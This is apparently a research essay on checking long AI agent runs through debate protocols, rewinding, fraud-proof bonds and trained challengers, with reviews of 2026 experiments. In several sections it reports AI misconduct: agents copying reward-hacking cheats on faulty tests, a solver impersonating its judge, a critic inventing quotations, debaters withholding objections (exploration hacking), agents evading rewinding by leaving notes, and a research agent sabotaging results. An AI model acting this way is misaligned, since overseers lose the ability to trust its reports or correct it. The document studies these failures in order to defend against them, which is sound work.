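The measure of sensitivity is *fractional block sensitivity*, which comes from the study of how many questions an algorithm must ask. A *sensitive block* is a set of subclaims whose answers would change the conclusion if all of them were reversed. The challenger gives each subclaim *i* a weight *tᵢ* of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. The smallest possible total,

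ρ = min (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*_q),

is the fractional block sensitivity. For the 66 papers, the challenger gives each a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. For the 50 papers, each needs a weight of 1, for a total of 50. This ρ is the same number as in prover-estimator debate.

The challenger can also use the weights to choose a subclaim. If it picks subclaim *i* with probability *tᵢ*/ρ, it picks one with a false answer at least once in ρ attempts on average. This holds for any false conclusion because correcting all the false answers would correct the conclusion, so the subclaims with those answers form a sensitive block. The challenger needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the subclaims, but it doesn't need to know which answers are false.

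Debate saves more judgements when the argument has several levels. Suppose the soundness of each paper depends on a majority of 99 smaller claims, and each of those on 99 more. Checking every claim at the lowest level would take 99³ = 970,299 judgements. If ρ is 4 at every level, one debate exposes a lie with probability at least 1/4³, or 1/64. The referee judges one claim per debate, and 191 debates would expose a lie at least 95 percent of the time.

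| Subclaims said to be true, and rule | ρ | After three levels, ρ³ |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of 99, majority needed | about 4 | 64 |
| 50 of 99, majority needed | 50 | 125,000 |
| All 99, all needed | 99 | 970,299 |

Two of the guarantees are stronger than in prover-estimator debate. They apply to each question instead of on average, and honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other side does. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's best strategy depends on the prover's, so developers would have to keep retraining the estimator as the prover changed. Li and colleagues therefore expect their version to be easier to train.

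They also prove that no other protocol can do much better under the same conditions. If every level of an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, the challenger and the referee together must ask at least

(1 − 2ε) × ρᵈ

questions to reach the right verdict with a probability of at least 1 − ε. For ρ = 4, three levels and a 5 percent chance of error, that means at least 58 questions. The proof assumes that the questions at the bottom are all different, since otherwise one answer could settle many of them. It also treats human judgement as a *black box*, meaning that the only way to find out what people would say is to ask. Classical proof systems get better results by examining the program they are checking. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do the same with human judgement, but hope that some weaker departure from the black-box assumption might help.

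Because of the bound, random checks can't replace a challenger who knows where the fault is. Halving the billing run gives claims of the form "both halves are in order". Each has a ρ of 2, and over twelve levels these multiply to 2¹² = 4,096, the number of steps. A challenger who knew only that one step was bad would have to check almost every step. The company can avoid this because it has the trace and can search for the edit before starting the dispute.

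For the claim about every possible invoice, the company could settle for a requirement that tolerates rare errors. Suppose the supplier says that every invoice is right, but the contract requires only 99 percent of them to be. If the supplier has broken the contract, at least 1 percent of the invoices are wrong. Checking 299 random invoices would then find an error at least 95 percent of the time, however many invoices there are. The company would have to accept that a rare error might go unnoticed.

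A majority of independent evidence makes an argument stable, but somebody has to judge whether the evidence is independent, as Brown-Cohen and Irving point out. Ninety-nine papers that analyse the same faulty data may all be wrong. A referee who doesn't know about the fault could check any number of them and accept each one.

### Doing without a challenger

In the protocol of Chen and colleagues, the referee checks a random sample of a single AI system's answers. This protocol needs no challenger, but it works only for ε-robust tasks, whose result holds even if a fraction ε of the answers are wrong. Li and colleagues show that such robustness is a special case of low fractional block sensitivity ρ, with ρ at most about 1/ε.

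In the three-level review of papers, suppose every claim the proposer calls true has 66 supporting subclaims out of 99. To reach a false conclusion, the proposer must give at least 17³ = 4,913 false answers at the bottom level, or about 0.5 percent of the total. The referee would need to check 591 random answers for a 95 percent chance of finding a false one, compared with 191 debates in the protocol of Li and colleagues. Many of the random checks fall on answers that don't affect the conclusion, which a challenger can ignore.

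The larger drawback of a single-prover proof is that the proposer must work out and commit to all 970,299 answers beforehand, whereas in a debate it states only 297, 99 at each level. The proof therefore reduces the referee's reading but not the proposer's work, which makes it unsuitable for arguments too large to write out. The parties also have to fix the whole computation in advance, so the proposer can't choose how to break down a claim as it goes.

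Chen and colleagues' most efficient version relies on cryptography, so its guarantee holds only against proposers with limited computing power. Their versions without cryptography require more work from the referee. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, found a more efficient way to avoid cryptography. The referee saves a snapshot of the AI system, asks it for one answer, restores the snapshot and asks for another. The system can't adapt its second answer to the first question because it has no memory of that question.

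The tests used artificial tasks in which an image classifier replaced the human judge. The largest task required about 67 million calls to the classifier, while the referee needed a median of about 76 calls across all tasks. On the largest task, checking took an eighth as long as repeating the computation, excluding a one-time preparation. Repeating the computation was faster on tasks with fewer than about seven million calls.

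Guan and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if the system can store anything the referee doesn't rewind. An agent with tools could leave itself a note in a file or send a message to another agent, so the referee would have to restore the agent's entire environment or cut off the agent's access to it.

*Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) develops proofs for long runs that the agent can update after every step, without keeping or repeating earlier steps. If the task is robust, the referee checks a sample of the outside sources' answers, using a secret key that keeps the proposer from learning which answers it will check. If the sources sign their answers, the task doesn't have to be robust, and the method works even when one wrong answer would change the result. Anyone can then check the proof without consulting the sources again.

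Signatures work well for databases and web services, such as the page with the company's pricing rule. They help less with human judgement, because a person would have to give and sign every answer the agent used, the work that scalable oversight is meant to save. A signature also proves only who gave an answer, not whether the answer is right, so a signed misjudgement passes the check.

### How the methods compare

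Fraud proofs and doubly-efficient debate can find a single fault in a long computation because an honest party has a complete account of the computation. The newer debate protocols work without such an account, but only if the arguments can withstand some errors. In the table, "proposer" includes the prover and "challenger" includes the estimator.

| Method | What the parties agree on at the start | Who selects the disputed part | What the referee does | When it fails |
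|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud proof | The program, its input and the starting state | The referee, by comparing the parties' hashes | Executes one step | No honest party can run the whole program, or its steps don't repeat exactly |
| Recursive debate | The question and what counts as a valid breakdown | The challenger | Judges one small claim | The honest side knows there is a flaw but can't find it |
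| Doubly-efficient debate | The instructions for the task, including which questions go to people | The challenger | Executes one instruction or puts one question to people | The full argument is too long to produce, or small errors in judgement change the result |
| Prover-estimator debate | The rule for combining subclaims and a limit on ρ | The proposer, after seeing the challenger's probabilities | Compares successive estimates and judges the last subclaim | A correct argument is too sensitive, or the proposer knows much more than the challenger |
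| Debate with random checks | The rule for combining subclaims and a limit on ρ | The challenger, at random with calculated probabilities | Judges one subclaim per debate, over many debates | A correct argument is too sensitive |
| Single-prover proof with unsigned answers | The whole computation and the share of wrong answers it can withstand | The referee, at random | Checks a proof and a sample of answers | A few wrong answers can change the result, or the full set of answers is too large to produce |

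## Giving someone reason to challenge

Suppose nobody at the billing company reads the agent's log. The trace shows the edit at step 2,731, and a referee could reject it in minutes, but nobody starts a dispute, so the supplier gets paid. A dispute procedure works only if somebody looks for faults, has the means to object, and does so before the result takes effect. Blockchain protocols use money and deadlines to get people to do this. An AI model has no money to lose, so its training has to give it a reason to object.

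### Bonds, rewards and deadlines

A validator who posts a claim about the state of Arbitrum's main network must deposit a *bond* of 3,600 ETH, Ethereum's currency. The validator gets the bond back when the claim becomes final and loses it if somebody refutes the claim. Arbitrum based the amount on the harm a dispute does to other users, who can't withdraw their assets until it ends. In October 2024, the network held about $3.4 billion, so at 5 percent interest, an extra week's wait would cost users about $3.27 million. The bond was worth about $9 million at the time.

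Optimism, the project behind the bisection game that Base used to run, requires a bond for every move. According to Optimism, the bond rises from 0.08 ETH for the opening claim to 60 ETH for the deepest move, and a game played to full depth ties up about 691 ETH. Whoever refutes a claim receives the bond posted with it, so a challenger can profit from refuting a false claim.

Deadlines stop a losing party from stalling. Anyone has about seven days to dispute a claim on Arbitrum, and the dispute can take another seven, so a last-minute objection can delay a result by two weeks. The windows are this long because an attacker may be able to *censor* a challenger by keeping their messages off Ethereum for a while. The designers assume that nobody can do this for more than a week in total. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* estimates that defenders need at least $12 million against an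 attacker prepared to spend $10 billion on censoring them.

### False identities and deliberate delay

An attacker can open thousands of accounts and post a different false claim from each. *Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024) explains why this was a problem for the original form of refereed delegation. If the referee hears the claims one after another, the attacker can delay the result indefinitely, but the honest party may run out of money if the referee hears them all at once.

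BoLD resolves all disputes at once, which limits the delay, and uses bonds to make attacking more expensive than defending. An attacker who places ten bonds at one level of the dispute can force the defenders to place ten at the level below, so each level's bond is six or seven times the one below it (3,600, 555 and 79 ETH). Arbitrum calculates that attackers have to spend $6.46 for every dollar the defenders need. Defenders who win get their costs back, but they have to put up the money first. Raising the ratio to 1,000 to one would require an opening bond of a million ETH.

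Optimism's game gives defenders no such advantage. Optimism states that the honest challengers together need more ETH than the attacker has. If they run out, a guardian with special powers can intervene and give them the attacker's bonds. Arbitrum's *Overview of BoLD* describes a similar backstop, a two-day period in which its Security Council can step in.

Dave makes the false claims eliminate one another in a tournament. In each round, it divides the claims into small groups, and each claim plays a bisection match against every other claim in its group. The honest side plays only a few matches per round, however many false claims there are. As in BoLD, each claim commits to a complete history of states.

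An honest claim can lose a match if an attacker censors its defenders. Defenders get an extra eight hours in each match, so an attacker must censor them for eight hours to make them miss a deadline. Dave eliminates a claim only after 21 losses, one more than an attacker who can censor for a week in total could force on an honest claim. It also matches claims with similar numbers of losses. Otherwise, the attacker could sacrifice claims close to elimination to preserve those with fewer losses.

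The table compares the three systems under an attack that costs one million ETH, using figures from *The Dave Fraud-Proof Algorithm*, a post by Dave's designers. The row for a single-level version of BoLD applies a formula by Victor Shoup, one of BoLD's designers.

| System | Opening bond | Funds the defenders need | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism | 0.08 ETH | 1,000,000 ETH | 1 week |
| BoLD, as deployed | 3,600 ETH | 150,000 ETH | 1 week |
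| BoLD with a single level | about 1,140 ETH | about 2,280 ETH | 1 week |
| Dave | 3 ETH | 7 ETH | 3 weeks |

The three-week figure for Dave applies to a faster variant that its designers have not yet fully studied. Their figures for the standard version imply almost five weeks.

Shoup, in *Fraud Proof Protocols*, objects that comparing Dave with the deployed BoLD is unfair. Dave checks its last step with a zero-knowledge proof, and BoLD could use a single level of dispute if it did the same. Suppose an attacker has a budget *T*, each claim requires a bond *B* and refuting a claim costs *P*. The attacker can post *T*/*B* false claims, so the defenders need

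*C* = (*T*/*B*) × *P* + *B*.

*C* is smallest when *B* is √(*TP*), where it equals 2√(*TP*). The cost of defending BoLD then grows with the square root of the attacker's budget, while the cost of defending Dave grows only with the logarithm of that budget.

Shoup's other objection is that Dave's low bond makes delay cheap. An attacker who pays 3 ETH can use a single false claim to prolong a dispute to 21 rounds of ten hours, or 8.75 days, which is 1.75 days longer than the usual week. Shoup estimates that the extra wait would cost users about 1.4 ETH in lost interest at ordinary rates of withdrawal, but more than 200 ETH if everyone wanted to withdraw at once. The right bond therefore depends on whether the designers want to prevent delays in ordinary conditions or during a mass withdrawal.

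Base abandoned its bisection game partly because of the need to fund every dispute. If challengers can't pay to contest every false claim, an uncontested one can become final.

A contract for agent work can prevent the attack with false identities by naming who may object. The company paying for the work counts as one party, however many copies of a model it uses to look for faults. It could still delay payment by raising one baseless objection after another, but making it forfeit a fee for each rejected objection would discourage this. The drawback of letting only the company object is that nobody else will look for faults if it doesn't, whereas a blockchain lets anyone object, so one attentive stranger is enough to protect everybody.

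### When checking stops paying

*Shades of Finality and Layer 2 Scaling* (2022) describes the *verifier's dilemma*, in which people are tempted to assume that somebody else has done the checking, even when it takes little work, and especially if cheating seems unlikely. Arbitrum's protocol pays nothing for a check that finds no fault. Optimism's *Bond Incentives* acknowledges that running a challenger costs money but assumes that the bonds challengers win will cover it.

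Suppose a check costs $100 and finding a false claim earns $10,000. Checking pays only if more than one claim in a hundred is false. Suppose also that a proposer gains $50,000 from an undetected false claim and loses a $200,000 bond if caught. Cheating breaks even when challengers check 20 percent of the claims, because

0.8 × $50,000 = 0.2 × $200,000.

If proposers cheated less than 1 percent of the time, challengers would stop checking, and cheating would become profitable again. The only stable outcome is that 1 percent of claims are false and challengers check 20 percent of all claims, so four out of five false claims get through. If the bond were doubled, challengers would check only 11 percent of claims, and 1 percent would still be false. To make cheating rarer, the designers would have to raise the reward or make checks cheaper.

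Truebit, a protocol for outsourced computing that Jason Teutsch and Christian Reitwießner proposed in 2017, plants errors so that challengers have a reason to check results. It occasionally requires a proposer to post a wrong result and pays a large prize to the challenger who finds it. If 3 percent of claims contain a planted error and the prize is $10,000, a check that costs $100 earns $300 on average, even if nobody cheats. Challengers can't tell planted errors from real ones, so they look for both. *Looking for Attention* (2025) proposes random attention tests for rollup validators for the same reason.

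Designers can also pay for proof that somebody did the checking. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *One Node, Two Roles*, analyse schemes that reward a validator for proving that it has executed the transactions. The weakness is that an operator can execute them once and collect rewards under many identities. If running a node costs *c*, each further identity costs *d* and the total reward doesn't fall as identities join, then a stable outcome with one identity per operator can include at most

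1 + 2*d*/*c*

operators. If another identity costs a tenth as much as another node, that is only one independent operator. For Arbitrum's main network, one scheme's default settings allow at most two. Making every identity do a longer proof raises the limit to 29.

The billing company could plant faults in some of its agent runs and pay challengers for finding them. The planted faults would have to look like real ones. Otherwise, a challenger could learn to spot a telltale clue, like the one in Who&When Pro, and collect the payments without getting better at finding real faults. The company also can't plant a kind of misconduct it hasn't thought of.

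### Training a model to object

When the challenger is a model, the developer can replace the bond with a penalty in training. Suppose the model gains one point for an objection that the referee upholds, loses four for one that the referee rejects, and gets nothing for staying silent. Objecting then raises its expected score only if the objection is more than 80 percent likely to succeed. A larger penalty makes the model more cautious, just as a larger bond would make a human challenger more cautious.

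Training a model to challenge faults raises a version of the verifier's dilemma. If one training run in a thousand contains a fault, a model that never objects loses almost no reward and sees few faults to learn from. Planting errors in the training runs solves this too. Once trained, the model needs no further reward to check what it is given, although somebody has to pay for the computation.

It is harder to know whether the trained model objects whenever it could. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out what a developer would have to show. A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The developer trains the agent through debate and has to defend four claims:

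1. Training has brought the debaters close to a point where neither could do much better with a different strategy.
2. At that point, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a set limit while the system is in use.
4. At that error rate, the system can't cause unacceptable harm.

The argument also assumes that the human judgements used in training are mostly right and that neither debater can win with an obfuscated argument.

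A challenger that holds back would undermine the first claim. In *exploration hacking*, a model avoids trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. For example, a challenger might never object to edited tests. Training then can't reward that objection, and a low rate of objections could mean either that the runs are clean or that the challenger is withholding objections.

Buhl and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to rule out that a debater is holding back. They suggest continuing to train one debater while the other stays fixed. If the fixed debater's reward hardly falls, that is some evidence that it wasn't holding back. Another idea is to give a trusted model many attempts at the same task and measure how much the extra attempts help, which indicates how much the debater should have been able to find. They don't think anyone can make a strong safety case along these lines today,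 but they expect further research to bring one closer.

### Copies as challengers

An honest party in a fraud proof only has to run the program correctly, but a model judging conduct also has to recognise the fault. If the supplier's agent and the company's challenger are copies of one model, the challenger may misread the pricing rule for the same reason the agent did. Ten copies may then provide no more independent checking than one node with ten identities. In VeriHarness, repeated runs often agreed on wrong values.

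Copies of the same model might also go easy on one another. Rewarding each debater for the other's loss during training discourages this, but two debaters with the same weights could still hold back in the same cases without communicating.

Agents also imitate one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions told the agents not to write code aimed at particular test inputs, and to say so if they couldn't solve the problem as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

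Most of the experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna, and 7 percent of its agents cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent.

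The experiment closest to a dispute added a reviewer, another copy of the same model, which read each submission and accepted or rejected it. The reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. The next agents could see these verdicts in the record, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw a cheat went on to cheat.

A copy can therefore be a good challenger when the rule is written down and the violation is visible in the code. The result doesn't show how well copies catch faults that are hard for the model to recognise. No reviewer in the experiments saw a record of cheats that earlier reviewers had accepted. Such a record could make reviewers lenient if they respond to it as the other agents did, so the company should give its challenger the trace and the rules without any earlier verdicts.

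Warnings worked much better before a cheat was accepted than after. When an honest agent warned its team about a cheat, 20 percent of the agents cheated if nobody had yet marked it as accepted, compared with 82 percent if someone had. Vaid also placed one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the code of six neighbours but no verdicts. Within three rounds, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent without warnings, but reached only 12 percent when honest agents posted them.

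Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The results may not carry over to other kinds of work.

### A challenger from another developer

The best argument for using a different developer's model is that its different training may help it notice what the first model misses. Vaid found that every OpenAI model in the study, and two open models, cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. If all the agents in a team had started cheating, a challenger that behaved like Opus 5.5 would still object.

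A model's developer is no guarantee that it won't cheat, though. As Vaid notes, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues found the opposite pattern in another setting, where Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Both studies measured how readily models cheat, but for a challenger it matters more whether models from different developers overlook the same faults. Neither study tested this, and models trained on much the same text may well share blind spots.

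Using an outside model to check the agent also raises practical objections. The company would have to show another supplier the whole trace, including its source code and its customers' invoices. The outside model can't settle an execution claim without the first developer's weights. It may also be weaker than the agent it is checking, in which case prover-estimator debate loses its guarantee. And an outside developer might benefit from making a competitor's agent look bad.

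For conduct disputes, I think the argument from different training is stronger, provided the outside model is about as capable as the agent. The referee checks every objection, so a biased challenger can waste time but can't decide the result. Because one valid objection is enough, the company could also run a copy of the agent's model as a second challenger alongside the outside model. Any limit on objections would then have to apply to both challengers combined.

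### Bonds for delegated agent work

Shi and Joo (2025), in *Operator*, propose bonds for work that nobody can check by executing one step. A customer publishes a task, and an agent deposits a bond, does the work and posts the result with its evidence. Anyone may then post a bond and contest the result within a set period. The network picks one or more verifiers, who also have bonds at stake, to rule on the dispute. Anyone may then contest their ruling before new verifiers within a new period.

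The bond *B* has to satisfy

*B* > *F*/*Pₑ*,

where *F* is the cost of challenging and *Pₑ* is the estimated probability that the work contains an error. If a challenge costs $50 and 2 percent of results are wrong, the bond has to exceed $2,500. If agents improve until one result in 10,000 is wrong, it has to exceed $500,000. This is the verifier's dilemma again, and Shi and Joo suggest paying some challengers to investigate whether or not they expect a profit.

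They argue that cheating is irrational when the condition holds, but the condition leaves out what a cheat gains. By their formula, an agent that submits a wrong result loses *Pₑ* × *B* on average. With a bond of $2,600 and a probability of 2 percent, that is $52, so an agent that saves $500 of computing by skipping the tests still gains $448 on average. The bond has to reflect the possible gain from cheating as well as the cost of a challenge.

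On Arbitrum, the last appeal ends with Ethereum executing an instruction. In Operator, a result or ruling becomes final if nobody contests it during a challenge period. It may go uncontested because it is right, but also because the next appeal would cost more than anyone could win, or because all the verifiers have the same habit of rounding up. Shi and Joo therefore want verifiers who don't share assumptions that hide errors, and they restrict the protocol to tasks where somebody can demonstrate a mistake at a reasonable cost. They also allow disputes to go to a higher authority, whose judgement is then final. They report no trial of the protocol.

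### Results that can wait and actions that can't

A blockchain can hold a withdrawal until the challenge period ends, and direct proof can shorten the wait. Base's *Faster Withdrawals* describes a cut from seven days to five for claims with only one kind of proof. Arbitrum announced in August 2026 that it had extended BoLD to confirm a claim without the full wait if a zero-knowledge proof and a committee both support it, though adoption on its main network still required a vote. Conduct disputes have no such shortcut, so they last as long as it takes a challenger to read the trace and a referee to judge it.

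Whether a dispute can help therefore depends on what can wait:

| Use | What waits | What a successful objection changes |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The reward for a run | The developer corrects the reward before it affects the model |
| Audit | The auditor's report | The findings, and how far the customer relies on the agent afterwards |
| Payment | The supplier's fee | The customer keeps some or all of the money |
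| Reversible work, such as a code change | The release | The customer rejects the change or restores the old version |
| A sent email, a leaked secret or a database deleted without a copy | Nothing | At most, who pays for the damage |

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a program on a blockchain that holds the fee until the client or an authorised third party approves the work. The billing company could use this and keep the repaired software off its live system for a week. If it found the edit at step 2,731 in that time, no customer would receive a wrong invoice. But if the agent had sent out corrected invoices during the run, a dispute would come too late to stop them.

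A challenge period on every irreversible action would soon stall the agent. If the agent has to send thirty emails, each depending on the reply to the one before, a one-day wait before each adds a month. The company can often make an action reversible instead, for example by copying a database before the agent deletes it. When it can't, it needs somebody to approve the action beforehand, with only as much checking as the delay allows.

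The fourth claim in the safety case of Buhl and colleagues depends on the same distinction. They call a setting *low-stakes* if the maximum damage from one decision, multiplied by the number of decisions before the developer next retrains the system, is small compared with everything at stake. If a bad decision costs at most $100 and the developer retrains the system every 1,000 decisions, the losses between retrainings can't exceed $100,000. The damage from an agent that is allowed to delete databases has no such limit. Even if only about one in a thousand of its deletions is a mistake, that one could destroy the only record of what customers owe.

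Buhl and colleagues keep the stakes low by restricting what their research agent can reach. It works in an offline data centre for about twelve hours at a time and sends back a single written report. The developers then reset the data centre. A separate copy that talks to the developers can't run code. The agent can still mislead its readers, but those readers can have other models dispute the report before anyone acts on it.

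## Testing whether the procedure improves oversight

The billing company could spend the money for a challenger and a referee on more tests or a second reviewer instead. The dispute procedure is worth the money only if it helps a weaker judge reach more correct verdicts on long runs than other methods do for the same effort. Clearing a blameless supplier counts as a correct verdict, just as catching a fault does.

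Accuracy and effort can change separately, so a test has to measure both. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people who reviewed legal cases with an AI assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took over 25 percent less time. The gain was less useful in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), where people looking for errors in agent runs worked faster and felt more confident with a new display but were hardly more accurate.

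### Debate experiments from 2018 to 2024

In the first experiments, by Irving and colleagues in 2018, debaters revealed parts of an image to help a limited judge classify it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes mixed results from later experiments. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that one or two rounds of debate didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. Michael and colleagues in 2023 and Khan and colleagues in 2024 had more success when the debaters could read the text and the judge couldn't. Kenton and colleagues found little or no benefit in 2024 when judges could see everything.

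A referee of a long agent run is somewhere between these two situations. It may open any step but can't practically read most of them, so debaters who have read the whole trace can probably still help by pointing to the right place.

### Debate experiments in 2026

Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. A model wrote a solution and argued for it, and a second copy of the model, the critic, agreed or disagreed. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct. They compared this with *consultancy*, in which the judge gets arguments only from the model that wrote the solution. They scored the judge using macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

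| Debaters | Judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (within chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (within chance) |

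In the three pairings that gained, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. Neither was true in the other two. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict, it had worked through the problem itself 82 percent of the time after consultancy but only 31 percent of the time after debate, because after debate it tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is plausible. Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first message, and leaving out the later exchanges made no measurable difference.

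Debate did much worse in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. One pair of strong models was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. Alone, the judges answered 19.6 percent of the questions correctly. After a debate in which each strong model had to defend its original answer, they answered 49.2 percent correctly, no better than tossing a coin between the two answers. When they instead read separate arguments from both strong models, they answered 57.0 percent correctly.

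The method that Jiang and colleagues propose scored 62.1 percent. The experts look together for the point on which their disagreement depends, and either may change its answer. They nearly always ended in agreement, and the judge accepted the shared answer in 605 of the 607 cases where they did. The judge therefore added almost nothing, and always believing the more accurate expert would have scored 64.6 percent. The method also assumes that both experts are trying to find the truth, which may not be so for a supplier's model defending the supplier's fee.

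*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested people as well as models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements about little-known scientific developments, such as supersonic airliners, in three turns of at most 100 words. Each person gave an answer, read one debate and answered again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With consultancy, it went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change that could be due to chance. Even after a debate, people were not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Groups did better when their members voted separately and more confident votes counted for more. Their accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

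Debate had mixed effects on the AI judges' accuracy. GPT-5.2 rose from 85 to 90 percent, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 percent, which may be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72 to 48 percent. Letting AI judges discuss the case could lower their accuracy. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 26 percent of the time, while a judge who alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 18 percent of the time. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

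### Debaters who learn to win

The debaters in all these experiments followed instructions but were not trained to win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained theirs in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learned to solve mathematics problems, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged which solutions earned a reward. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic.

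Adding a critic that earned a reward when the judge rejected a solution kept the judge accurate for much longer. The solver's best accuracy rose only from 72.6 to 74.7 percent, but it stayed near that level instead of declining. Without a word limit, the critic wrote at such length that it won almost every debate. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left little room to explain a subtle error.

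Training also failed in *When Debate Fails* (2026), where Guan and Hou trained Llama models with one to eight billion parameters on prover-estimator debate, using questions about long texts. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent with no clear trend, and the prover hardly changed its behaviour. The models were small, the debates shallow and the reward signal noisy. The researchers planted no hidden flaws, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether the protocol can defeat obfuscated arguments.

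A debater might also win honestly while misleading the judge about something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) analyse this possibility mathematically in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, without testing any models. In their example, a debater who has to show that a bridge is unsafe picks evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance. In doubly-efficient debate, a debater could similarly shift every probability it states slightly in one direction.

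They prove that nudges smaller than 1/(16*d*) barely affect the debater's chance of winning, where *d* is the protocol's precision setting. The leaked information grows with the number of steps times the square of the nudge. With *d* at 150, its smallest printed value, the nudge has to stay below 1/2,400, so the leak would become substantial only after several million steps. A debater arguing in ordinary language has far more freedom, because it can choose which true facts to mention. As a remedy, Holland and colleagues propose averaging the errors over a window of steps, which exposes a steady bias too small to detect at any single step. A window of 100 steps can detect a bias about a tenth as large as the smallest one detectable at a single step.

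### Why the results conflict

The judge's knowledge explains some of the disagreement. People in Carro and colleagues' experiment knew little about the topics, while the larger AI judges were already right most of the time and had less room to improve. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that a critic helps only if it has knowledge the judge lacks. A judge can also be too weak to use good advice. Qwen3-4B did not improve with debate, and Jiang and colleagues used judges of similar strength.

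The rules for taking sides also differed. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with a correct solution, so its disagreement was informative. When each debater must defend a fixed answer, they always disagree, and the judge must decide who is right from the arguments alone. A challenger in a billing dispute should therefore be free to say that the run is clean.

The studies also disagree about rebuttals. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from them. Kenton and colleagues found that a reply from the solver made no difference to the standard judge but helped a deliberately weakened one. By then the critic had learned to invent quotations, and the solver could point this out. Rebuttals may matter mainly when one side has learned to bluff and the judge can't detect it unaided. But these studies differ in several ways, so they can't show which difference matters most.

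### Experiments on agent runs

Most of this evidence comes from questions and answers that a judge can read in minutes. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of oversight methods, calls the evidence for debate mainly theoretical and considers it too early to rank the methods for agents in real use. *Where Did It All Go Wrong?* (2025) applies competing arguments to agent runs. Each of several AI agents argues that its assigned step caused a failure, and a final judge weighs their arguments. The procedure starts from a failed run, so it can't show whether the judge would correctly find no fault in a run without errors.

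Experiments with a single AI reviewer address that question better. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk and produced 100 correct runs of about six steps each. He then made 300 faulty versions by changing one step in a correct run, so the exact position of every fault was known. He replayed the altered calls to get genuine replies from the tools.

A reviewer model with 14 billion parameters saw only the customer's request and the final reply. It flagged 61 percent of the faulty runs, but also 33 percent of the clean ones. Many faults, such as a refund without the required check, left the reply unchanged. The reviewer flagged those runs exactly as often as the clean runs they came from, so it hadn't detected those faults. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged 86 percent of the faulty runs and none of the clean ones.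 A smaller model flagged 99 percent of the faulty runs and every clean run. Mohammadi recommends subtracting the rate for the matching clean runs from the rate for the faulty ones, which gives the smaller model a score of about zero.

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a false expert opinion could sway four AI judges, which could run code and inspect files as they examined real agent runs. Adding a false statement that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict overturned up to 40 percent of the verdicts a judge had previously got right. In most of the overturned verdicts from the two Claude judges, the judge had investigated and reached the right conclusion, then deferred to the expert. On four of the five sets of tasks, false claims that a run had failed misled the judges more than false claims that it had succeeded. A challenger's accusation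 could also push a judge toward finding a fault. If the test used only faulty runs, that verdict would count as correct and make the procedure look better than it is.

### A test for agent disputes

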